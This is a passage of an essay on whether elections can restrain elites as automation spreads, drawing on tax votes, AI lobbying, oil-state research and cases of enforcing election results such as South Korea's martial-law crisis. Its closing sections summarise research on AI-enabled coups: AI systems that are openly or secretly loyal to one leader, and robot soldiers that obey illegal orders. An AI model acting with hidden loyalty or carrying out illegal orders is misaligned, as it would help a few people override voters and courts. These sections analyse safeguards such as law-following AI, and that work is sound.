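| Massachusetts, 2022 | Extra 4% tax on income above $1 million | Voters approved it, with about 52% in favor |
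| United States, 2025 | Let the top income tax rate return from 37% to 39.6% | Congress made 37% permanent |
| Norway, 2025 | Cut or abolish the wealth tax | The governing Labour Party defended the tax and won re-election |
| France, 2025 | Minimum yearly tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million | The National Assembly passed it in February, the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October |
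| Switzerland, 2025 | 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs | 78% of voters rejected it |

The American case best fits the claim that policy follows the rich. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 58% of Americans wanted higher taxes on household incomes above $400,000. That July, Congress extended the existing tax cuts and cut spending on health care and food aid for the poor. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the poorest tenth of households would lose about $1,200 a year and the richest tenth would gain about $13,600. However, voters had just elected a president and a Congress that promised to extend the tax cuts. Voters choose between whole programs, and many who wanted higher taxes on the rich cared more about prices or immigration.

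In France, an Ifop poll commissioned by the Socialist Party in September 2025 found 86% support for a tax on very large fortunes, which would have applied to roughly 1,800 households. The National Assembly rejected the tax the next month by 228 votes to 172. Opponents said it would drive founders of technology companies abroad, because a founder can be worth billions on paper and have little cash to pay with. Some deputies surely believed this, and some were closer to the people who would have paid the tax than to their voters. The vote doesn't show which motive prevailed.

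Swiss voters had no such intermediaries and still rejected a 50% tax by almost four to one. They may have thought it unfair, or feared that the richest taxpayers would leave, as several had threatened to do. If that fear decided the vote, the threat to move capital swayed voters directly. Norway is the best evidence that voters can resist this threat. Some of its richest people moved to Switzerland after the government raised the wealth tax in 2022, and business owners campaigned against the tax before the 2025 election, but voters re-elected the government that kept it.

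Massachusetts shows that a tax on the rich can survive once voters pass it. The state's tax on high incomes raised more than $2 billion in its first full fiscal year, well above forecasts. It had advantages that a national wealth tax would lack. The rate was modest, it applied to income rather than wealth, and unions with money and members paid for the campaign. In California, a health workers' union went much further by proposing a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth for the November 2026 ballot. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it because he expected billionaires to leave the state. Unions financed both campaigns, so neither shows what voters could achieve without organized labor.

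### Large technology companies in court

American officials have also brought antitrust suits accusing Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple of monopolization. The Google and Meta cases began in Donald Trump's first term, continued under Joe Biden and reached judgment in Trump's second, so changes of government did not end them.

Google and Meta avoided the forced sales that the government sought in two major antitrust cases. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. He did ban exclusive contracts and order Google to share some search data with competitors. That November another judge ruled that Meta did not have an illegal monopoly, five years after the government had sued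 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

Voters influence antitrust cases only indirectly. They elect the president who appoints the prosecutors, but judges with lifetime posts decide the cases and must apply the law to the evidence. A ruling for Meta is therefore not proof of elite capture. The delay is better evidence that elections are a weak check. A company keeps its profits during five years in court, and the market may have changed by the time it loses. In AI, where a company can go from small to dominant in two or three years, a remedy that slow might come too late.

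The European Union acts faster because its officials can impose fines before a case goes to court. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €2.95 billion. Trump threatened tariffs in response. In such disputes, a company's home government can use its power for or against foreign voters, and European voters have no say in who leads the US government.

### Laws on AI

The owners of AI companies are an economic elite with an unusually strong interest in politics because governments are only now writing the rules for their products. They have lost some political fights. In 2025 several companies and investors wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from its budget bill by 99 votes to 1, after governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice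 Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry some of what Congress had refused.

State legislatures passed laws that the AI industry had fought, but usually in weaker form. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models liable for some catastrophic harms. A year later he signed a milder one, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and then postponed it.

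Elected politicians regulated companies that had far more money than the laws' supporters, but the companies kept the cost low. The industry was also divided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the California law, while other developers and investors opposed it. Voters gained from that division, much as they might from Saint-Paul's makers of sophisticated goods, but that benefit depended on the companies continuing to disagree.

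### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 investors and executives founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light set of national AI rules in place of state laws, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards.

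These sums are large for one industry but a small share of all election spending. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $8.9 billion on the 2022 federal elections, so $125 million would have been about 1.4% of the total. The money can matter much more in a primary, where few people vote and most voters know little about the candidates.

Heavy spending has had mixed results in recent American elections. In 2024 committees funded by cryptocurrency companies spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had been skeptical of the industry, and he lost by less than four points. But Trump carried the state by eleven points, so Brown might have lost anyway. In April 2025 Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to elect a conservative to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and the candidate lost by about ten points. Gelman cites the 2025 New York mayoral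 election as another case where money failed, since Andrew Cuomo lost despite his rich supporters. Voters seem hardest to sway when a race is well known and the donor becomes an issue.

Committees can also influence politicians they never campaign against. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Even if the attack failed, other legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too. If that keeps them from introducing such bills, studies of responsiveness will miss the effect.

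The general election results won't be known until after Americans vote on 3 November 2026. The committees will probably advertise high success rates that mostly mean little. Suppose a committee supports 50 candidates, 40 of them in seats their party always wins. If those 40 win, along with 4 of the 10 in close races, the committee can claim that 88% of its candidates won, even though it lost 6 of the 10 races its money could have decided.

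## Elections in states that live on oil instead of their citizens' work

Rich democracies still get most of their revenue from taxing people's work, so their elections cannot show what a vote is worth to people the state does not need. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil. Pumping oil takes few workers, and most of the customers are abroad. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) reports that in the mid-1990s, exports of oil and other fuels were worth 38% of national income in Oman, 19% in Venezuela and 13% in Norway. Other mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth 35% in Botswana.

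### How oil money can weaken voters

A government with oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may care less how it spends the money. It can also win support with public jobs and subsidies, or hire more police to deal with opponents. Ross tested these explanations and the possibility that oil makes a country rich without the social changes that usually favor democracy. The tax explanation comes from European history, in which parliaments gained power by bargaining with kings who needed money. John Waterbury, a regional specialist whom Ross quotes, doubted that it applied to the Middle East, because heavy taxes there had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

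*Testing the Neocon Agenda* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2007) turns the tax explanation into a simple model. Politicians want to divert public money into patronage, such as bribes for voters, but taxes lead citizens to watch them. In a country with no other safeguards, politicians can divert half of all revenue if the tax rate is 50%, and three quarters if it is 25%. The table applies the model to a country whose citizens earn 100 in total, with and without 50 in government oil revenue.

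| | No oil | Oil income of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate that yields the most patronage | 50% | 25% |
| Government revenue | 50 | 75 |
| Diverted into patronage | 25 | 56 |
| Left for public services | 25 | 19 |

Oil raises the government's revenue by half, but spending on public services falls. Citizens pay 25 less in tax, and some of the patronage reaches them. If courts and the press cut diversion to a fifth of these amounts, oil would instead raise spending on services from 45 to 64. Under full automation, people without wages would pay little tax, and the owners of the machines would have the most reason to watch the government.

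Collier and Hoeffler's data for 1970 to 2001 partly fit the model. Developing countries with both large resource incomes and competitive elections grew more slowly, unless strong checks and balances limited the government. Resource income also eroded those checks over time.

### The dispute over the evidence

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. A kingdom that was a dictatorship before it found oil might have remained one anyway. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight did,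 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Comparing a country only with its own past hides any improvement it missed. Suppose the average democracy score of oil states rises from 30 to 40 while that of other states rises from 40 to 65. The oil states have become more democratic, but they have probably missed most of an improvement they would otherwise have shared.

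The two centuries of data also contain little oil until near the end. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

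The size of oil's effect on democracy is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by almost five points if it began in 1984. They acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. Still, the timing suggests that oil helps dictators mainly when the state gets the profits, which matters for AI because its profits now go mostly to private companies.

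### Democracies with oil

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Andersen and Ross, citing other studies, report that it has no average effect on democracies. However, Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that major resource discoveries since 1950 harmed democratic institutions, though they raised incomes and schooling.

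Drago and Laine cite a study to show that democracies can escape the damage, but it offers weaker support than they suggest. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examined developing countries after the year their rate of oil discoveries peaked. Masi and Ricciuti expected rulers to tighten their grip on the remaining oil after the peak. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had no such peak but had similar democracy scores and economies beforehand. India's mix, for example, was mostly Japan and Costa Rica.

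Masi and Ricciuti dropped three countries that they could not match well. The remaining twelve had democracy scores that were on average 8% lower than those of their matches. India and Colombia, the only two with very high scores beforehand, showed no clear effect. But oil and other natural resources provided only about 2% of India's national income and 7% of Colombia's before their peaks, so neither government lived on oil. Norway and Britain were not in the sample.

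The histories of individual countries show more about the order in which elections and resource money arrived.

| Country | Elections | Resource money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliament could bring down governments from 1884, and nearly all adults could vote from 1913 | Oil found in 1969 | Governments still lose elections and leave office |
| Botswana | Multiparty elections from 1965 | Diamonds found in 1967 | One party won every election until 2024, then lost and left |
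| Venezuela | Lasting democracy from 1958 | Large oil exports from the 1920s, and a state takeover in 1976 | Rival parties took turns in office for four decades, then elected presidents dismantled the checks on their power |

Norway fits the idea that strong institutions protect a democracy from oil. Botswana fits it less neatly, because its elections began only two years before diamonds were discovered there and its institutions were new. Its ruling party also held power for the first 58 years of independence. When it lost, diamond sales had slumped and the government was short of money. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had finished counting.

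Venezuela had oil wealth before it became a democracy, yet its democracy lasted forty years while armies overthrew elected governments in Brazil, Chile and Argentina. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich Latin American countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbors. One likely reason is that oil money let parties help the poor without taxing the rich heavily, so the rich had less reason to back a coup.

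That arrangement depended on the oil price. Prices fell in the 1980s, the government cut subsidies, and in 1989 soldiers killed hundreds of people during riots over higher fares. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998. In late 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company began a two-month strike to force him out. He dismissed about 18,000 of them and stayed in office. Rising oil prices then gave him money for popular social programs, while his allies took control of the courts and the election authority.

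### When voters also need the threat of revolt

In *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, Cabrales and Hauk modeled voters who can punish a government both at an election and by revolting. They mention general strikes as an example of voters' power outside elections. In the model, the governing party and its rivals each promise voters a share of the oil money, and voters may revolt if the winner's promise is too small.

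Suppose the oil is worth 100 per voter under the current government. Opposition parties compete, so they promise voters everything they could get from the oil. They could get 90 if civil servants stay on after a change of government, and 20 if the people who know how to run the industry leave with the old government. A revolt is worth 50 to each voter, after allowing for its cost and the risk of failure. If schooling stays the same, the model's formulas give these offers from the governing party.

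| | Opposition could deliver 90 | Opposition could deliver 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can revolt | 62 | 50 |
| Voters cannot revolt | 62 | 38 |

Voters who can no longer threaten revolt lose nothing if the opposition could govern well, because the governing party already has to offer them more than a revolt would bring. They lose 12 if the opposition is weak. Cabrales and Hauk found some support for the model in data on 59 countries. More oil and gas income went with more schooling in the 20 best-governed countries, including Norway, and with less in the other 39, including Venezuela. The model's explanation is that a weakly governed state may not want to educate people who could run the oil industry after a revolt.

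The model supports the view that elections can restrain an elite even when no threat backs them, but only where voters have a capable alternative government. It assumes that the winner keeps its promise and that a defeated government leaves, so it cannot show whether people who are unable to revolt could make a government accept defeat.

### What rulers give people who have no real vote

Without competitive elections, oil money may or may not reach ordinary people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, still worse than the sub-Saharan African average. The comparison favors Oman because it began exporting oil in 1967, almost thirty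 years before Equatorial Guinea had much oil.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from the threats the two rulers faced. A left-wing movement fought Oman's government from the 1960s until the mid-1970s and came to demand its overthrow. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, fought the rebels but also built clinics and schools to win over their supporters. In a worldwide comparison, oil states whose rulers faced organized movements of this kind had secondary school enrollment about 15 percentage points higher than other oil states within 15 years. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because schools and clinics do not satisfy people who want their own country.

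Oman's rulers answered a threat with welfare instead of the vote, as Bismarck did in Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect such benefits to shrink once the danger had passed, but Oman's lasted for decades after the rebellion ended. Eibl and Hertog suggest that benefits are hard to withdraw because cuts give opponents something to unite against. Rulers who keep benefits for this reason are still responding to a kind of threat. When Omanis protested in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 public jobs. A ruler whose machines could break up any protest would have less reason to make or keep such promises.

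### Where the comparison with oil fails

| Oil states | Full automation | Voters' prospects compared with oil states |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need soldiers, officials and oil workers | They might need almost nobody | Worse |
| Most Norwegians work and pay tax | Few people would earn wages | Worse |
| Oil fields cannot move | Software and profits can | Worse |
| Most oil states were not democracies when the money arrived | AI would also arrive in long-established democracies | Better there |
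| Income swings with the oil price | Machines would produce nearly everything, so income might be steadier | Better |
| The state usually owns the oil or takes most of the profit | Private companies own most AI | Uncertain |

The few people who work in oil can have enormous leverage. In late 1978 strikers cut Iran's oil output from almost six million barrels a day to about one and a half million, which helped bring down the shah. In July 2022 Norway's government stopped an oil and gas strike on the day it began, because the strike threatened Europe's gas supply. So no oil state shows what happens when nobody can stop production.

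Norway is a particularly weak test of whether elections can check elites without labor leverage, because Norwegian voters still have that leverage. Money from its oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget each year, and taxes on ordinary work and spending pay for most of the rest.

Private ownership of AI companies could help or hurt voters. A would-be dictator would not automatically control their profits, as he would those of a state oil company, and the companies might resist him. But they could also use their profits to influence the government, as the owners do in Saint-Paul's model. If a ruler seized the companies, the country would come much closer to a rentier state.

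### Following Norway's order of events

Norway decided how to share its oil income while other taxes still funded the state. Parliament introduced a special oil tax in 1975, which now brings the total rate on oil profits to 78%. It created the oil fund in 1990, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return. Other countries could likewise tax AI companies, or take shares in them, before AI profits become the state's main income and while workers can still punish a government that refuses.

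A public stake in companies would cost their owners little at first. If the public takes a 20% stake in companies that earn 1% of national income, the owners give up 0.2% of national income. If machines later raise those companies' share to 60%, the public receives 12%. The owners would then have a reason to cancel the stake, so the commitment problem returns. But they would have to take away something people already own, which is harder than blocking a new tax.

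Norway may have avoided the damage for reasons other than this sequence. It was already fairly rich and equal, and it is impossible to tell from one success which of these things mattered. Norway could also tax oil heavily because the fields, unlike AI companies, could not leave. Even a low tax on AI could slow investment.

A fund partly avoids the problem of companies moving, because it can buy shares in them wherever they are. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in the companies that make AI chips and models. It is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and a yearly return of 3% would be over $10,000 a person. Americans would need a fund of about $120 trillion to have as much each, which is roughly two thirds of all the wealth American households own.

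Universal basic capital would give everyone their own share of capital instead of leaving it all with the state. The United States has started on a tiny scale, with a 2025 law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 at 18, and a 3% return on that would be about $100 a year. Such small sums may do little to keep the peace. Cordella and Onder (*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, 2020) concluded that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving them a small share can trigger it.

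People can also lose their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Boix's rule that people may spend only the returns would prevent such sales.

Heavy taxes on AI could weaken voters, because a government that lived on them would be much like one that lives on oil. One answer is to pay the money out to citizens and then tax part of it back. In Collier and Hoeffler's model, being taxed would give people a reason to watch the government again, but a government that could cut the payments might not fear being watched.

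Alaska shows that voters will defend such payments. Its state fund, built from oil revenue, has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. Losing a dividend is also the kind of clear public signal that Weingast and Fearon describe, since everyone misses the same payment at the same time. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by half to fill a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the following year. The dividend depends on the legislature, so Alaskans have to protect it with their votes.

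A public fund does not protect elections by itself. Kuwait has had one since 1953 and an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended it for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their public jobs and subsidies but lost their vote for the body that could question his ministers.

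## Who enforces an election result when a leader refuses it

Kuwait's emir could suspend parliament because police, soldiers and officials kept following his orders. An elected leader who wants to ignore an election result needs the same obedience, often from people who voted against him.

### From a count to a change of government

Only some of the people who turn a count of votes into a change of government depend on labor leverage.

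| Who acts | What they can do if a leader rejects the result | Does it need labor leverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Election officials | Publish the true count | No |
| Judges | Dismiss false claims of fraud and order a handover | No |
| Legislators | Confirm the winner, end emergency rule, impeach | No |
| Civil servants | Refuse to pay or work for the loser | Only the state's need for their own work |
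| Police and soldiers | Refuse to attack voters or legislators | No, they have military leverage |
| Crowds | Fill streets and make force costly | No, but police have to hesitate |
| Strikers | Cut output and tax revenue | Yes |

In the United States, officials and judges enforced the 2020 result without a strike. On 2 January 2021 Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find 11,780 votes", one more than his losing margin there. Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused. Courts rejected nearly all of the about sixty lawsuits brought by Trump and his allies, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to set aside the states' results. A few local union federations had discussed a general strike in case Trump stayed in office, but never called one.

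### Six hours in Seoul

South Korean voters elected an opposition majority to the National Assembly in April 2024. That December, President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had more than two years left in his term, tried to shut the Assembly down. This timeline comes from Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, The Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th* and Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*.

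| Time, 3–4 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls legislators to the Assembly, and the leader of Yoon's own party soon backs annulment |
| 11 p.m. | Martial law takes effect |
| Around midnight | Armed troops, including special forces, enter the Assembly grounds |
| 1:03 a.m. | Legislators vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and soldiers soon begin to withdraw |
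| 4:29 a.m. | Yoon says he will accept the vote |

Yoon had ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag legislators out before enough of them arrived to hold a vote, according to the Constitutional Court ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). He phoned the national police chief six times, and police blocked the entrances. DW reported that citizens helped legislators climb the walls and staff barricaded the chamber. Soldiers broke windows to enter the building but did not stop the vote.

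South Korea's Constitutional Court concluded that the National Assembly could vote to lift martial law in December 2024 only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The court held eleven hearings and heard sixteen witnesses before ruling, so its finding is better evidence than the accounts either side gave that night. The soldiers obeyed slowly rather than mutinying, which gave the legislators enough time to vote.

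The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, called an indefinite general strike after legislators voted to lift martial law. Reports differ over whether Yoon had already backed down by then, but the call came too late to explain how legislators reached the chamber. Union members were in the crowd outside, according to UE's *Korean Unions Help Defeat Martial Law, Strike to Demand Impeachment of President*, but there they had the same power as anyone else who stood in front of a military vehicle.

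Strikes may have mattered more in the following days, though short stoppages at car factories were probably a minor part of the pressure on legislators. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Hyundai's 43,000-member union and a smaller one at GM Korea planned four-hour stoppages on 5 and 6 December. On 7 December most of Yoon's party boycotted an impeachment vote, which failed. A second motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed. By then legislators had also seen huge rallies and heard commanders describe Yoon's orders.

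Enforcement almost failed again in January 2025. Yoon's security guards used barricades to keep out investigators who had a court warrant for his arrest, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026). Investigators arrested him only on 15 January, when they returned with far more police and most of the guards stood aside. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April, and the opposition leader Lee Jae Myung won the presidency in June.

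Yoon's opponents won without a public consensus. Leaders of his party rejected his use of troops at first, but the public later divided sharply, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. The judges could rule without waiting for agreement, and most police officers could carry out the ruling whether or not they liked it.

South Korea is strong evidence that people can defeat an attack on an elected parliament without stopping production. The threat of strikes may still have mattered, because Yoon and his generals knew that unions could shut down car plants and railways if the troops stayed. Nobody can measure how much that discouraged them.

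### Brazil's judges, commanders and truck drivers

In Brazil, some of the people who could stop the economy wanted to overturn the election. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat President Jair Bolsonaro by 50.9% to 49.1% on 30 October 2022. Truck drivers and other Bolsonaro supporters then blocked hundreds of roads, and many called for the army to intervene. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the police to clear the roads. The police moved slowly at first, but most blockades ended within days, after Bolsonaro also asked his supporters to leave.

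The same judge headed the electoral court, which runs Brazil's elections and had announced the result on the night of the vote. In November he rejected a petition from Bolsonaro's party to cancel votes from more than half of the voting machines, and fined the party and its allies about $4 million. Because judges controlled the count, Bolsonaro could not order his ministers to change it.

According to police investigators and the officers' later testimony, Bolsonaro then met the three commanders of the armed forces in December to discuss a draft decree reversing the result. The heads of the army and air force refused to support it, while the head of the navy offered his troops. Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping that the army would join them. It did not, and police retook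 the buildings that evening.

The electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and in September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison for plotting a coup. Strikes played no visible part in defending the result. Foreign governments had warned Brazil's generals against a coup, and the generals may have doubted that one would succeed. Still, the outcome depended heavily on two officers, and a different army commander might have supported the coup.

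### When strikers enforced the result

Strikers have sometimes protected an elected government when soldiers would not. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in power. Senior officers refused to fire on other soldiers, and the government fled. Around twelve million workers went on strike. Trains, gas and electricity stopped in much of the country, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. Full automation would make it impossible to defeat a coup this way.

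Guatemala faced a milder version of this problem. Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, won the presidency by a wide margin in August 2023. Prosecutors responded by seizing records of the count and trying to suspend his party. In October Indigenous leaders called a national stoppage, and protesters blocked more than a hundred roads, some of them for weeks. Fuel and food ran short. In December the Constitutional Court ordered Congress to let the winners take office. The United States revoked the visas of about a hundred legislators, and Arévalo took the oath in January 2024.

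Many of the Guatemalan protesters were farmers and market traders, whose leverage came from closing roads. Road closures would also stop driverless lorries, so people without jobs could still disrupt an automated economy, but only until the police cleared them away. A dockers' strike does not depend on police restraint in this way, because police can move a crowd off a road more easily than they can unload a ship.

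*Striking It Free?* (Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, 2018) found that civil resistance campaigns were more likely to succeed when organized labor took part. Unions can make repression more damaging to a government and bring their members out together. But they may also join campaigns that already look likely to win, which would exaggerate their effect. Many of these campaigns were against dictatorships, with no independent court or parliament to help them, so the finding is a better guide to overthrowing a dictator than to defending an election in a country that still has both.

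### Poland and Hungary change governments

Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, filled the country's highest constitutional court with allies and turned public television into a party mouthpiece. In the October 2023 election, 74% of voters turned out, the highest share since the end of communism. Law and Justice came first, but three opposition groups together won 248 of the 460 seats. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, let it try to form a government. It lost a confidence vote in December, and Donald Tusk took over two days later.

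No strike forced the handover. The Women's Strike, which hundreds of thousands of Poles joined after a 2020 ruling against abortion, consisted mostly of marches, though it may have helped bring young people to the polls. The trade union Solidarity, whose strikes had helped end communist rule, backed the Law and Justice candidate for president in 2025. Unions have their own political loyalties, so even those with strong leverage may not support the side that wants independent courts.

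Karol Nawrocki won Poland's presidential election with 50.9% of the vote. Some supporters of Prime Minister Donald Tusk demanded a recount because of errors at some polling stations. The speaker of parliament, Szymon Hołownia, said people had urged him to delay the new president's oath, and he refused. Hołownia's own side had lost, so his refusal is a useful test of whether officials will uphold a result that goes against them. Nawrocki can now veto laws that would undo his allies' changes to the courts, and the government lacks the three-fifths majority needed to overrule him, so Poland has only partly reversed its democratic backsliding.

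In 2022 Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, made teachers' strikes almost useless by requiring schools to keep running, but teachers' votes still counted. In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats under Fidesz's own election rules, which favored the largest party, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán conceded that night.

Hungary better supports the view that elections can sustain themselves, since V-Dem had already stopped classing it as a democracy. But both countries belong to the European Union, which had withheld billions of euros from them over the state of their courts, and both economies needed their workers. Both governments also left office when they lost, so neither case shows who would have enforced the result if they had refused.

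### How many voters punish their own side

Voters act before any of the people in the table, since they decide whether a leader who attacks elections gets into office. Their help would be valuable because democratic backsliding is common. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025. It also moved the United States from its top category, liberal democracy, to electoral democracy, which requires real elections but not limits on the executive as strong as those in the top category.

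Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how much American voters would give up to defend democracy by asking them to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose parties and policies varied. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in that party's strongholds. On average, candidates who took such a position lost about 12% of their vote share. The loss fell to about 3.5% when the candidates differed on party and policy as real ones usually do.

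Most voters in the experiment would not give up their party or their preferred taxes to punish a modest attack on democracy. They might react more strongly if a leader cancelled an election, because such a clear signal helps people resist together. A small group of principled voters can also decide a close race. The winning margin was less than two percentage points in the presidential elections in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2025.

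A leader rarely loses for undemocratic conduct alone. Poles were also angry about prices and abortion restrictions, and Hungarians about corruption and a stagnant economy. Voters protect democracy most reliably when an undemocratic government also governs badly. An automated economy that kept incomes rising might remove that protection, even if everyone kept the right to vote.

### When machines carry out the orders

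Boix points out that how hard it is to exclude people from voting, by fraud or by law, has always depended on the technology available to the government and its opponents. Automation would make exclusion easier, especially where it now takes people to carry it out. If armed robots had surrounded South Korea's parliament, legislators would still have had the right to end martial law, but they might never have reached the chamber.

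*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. They might be secretly loyal, for example because executives at an AI company trained them that way. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. All three scenarios assume AI much more capable than today's, and the first two also assume that armies and governments deploy it widely.

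Robot soldiers could enable a coup that nobody planned when the soldiers were bought. In one scenario, a government buys them during a confrontation with a rival country and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. This omission matters only years later, when a president gives an illegal order.

Human soldiers protect elections partly because a coup needs many of them to obey. If it needs twenty unit commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12%. Twenty robot units running copies of the same system would probably all obey or all refuse.

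Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of that protection. If each of three suppliers' systems independently had a 10% chance of obeying an illegal order, the chance that all three obeyed would be one in a thousand. But a coup may not need all three, and the chance that at least one obeyed would be 27%. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so the other systems would have to be willing and able to stop the coup.

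### Machines that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training government AI to refuse illegal orders, including orders from its own users. It contrasts this with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble. Human officials have personal reasons to refuse, including the risk of prison, which software doesn't face. A South Korean court sentenced Yoon's defense minister to 30 years in prison, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*.

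Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, but current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal text. The plan is to test each system before the government may use it for work such as policing, surveillance or prosecution. In the United States, Congress could refuse to pay for systems that fail. Relying on lawsuits afterwards would be too weak a safeguard, because legal immunity protects much of what governments do. If a prison warden illegally withholds a prisoner's medicine, the prisoner can sue the warden, but there may be nobody to sue if an AI system gave the order.

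The hardest problem is deciding what the law requires during a crisis. An AI system could try to predict how a court would rule, but some disputes over a president's powers never reach a court. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that relying on such predictions might conflict with the American president's own authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If an AI system always accepted the president's interpretation, it would restrain everyone except the president, who is the person most able to stage a coup.

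South Korea shows both the idea's promise and this difficulty. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule, while soldiers had less than three hours. A law-following machine could have quickly detected that the prime minister had not countersigned the declaration and that Yoon had not notified the Assembly. But the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reported that Yoon later falsified the proclamation to hide his failure to consult the cabinet. A leader who prepared such a forgery in advance might have fooled the machine. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less information about current events than people do, which would make them easier to deceive.

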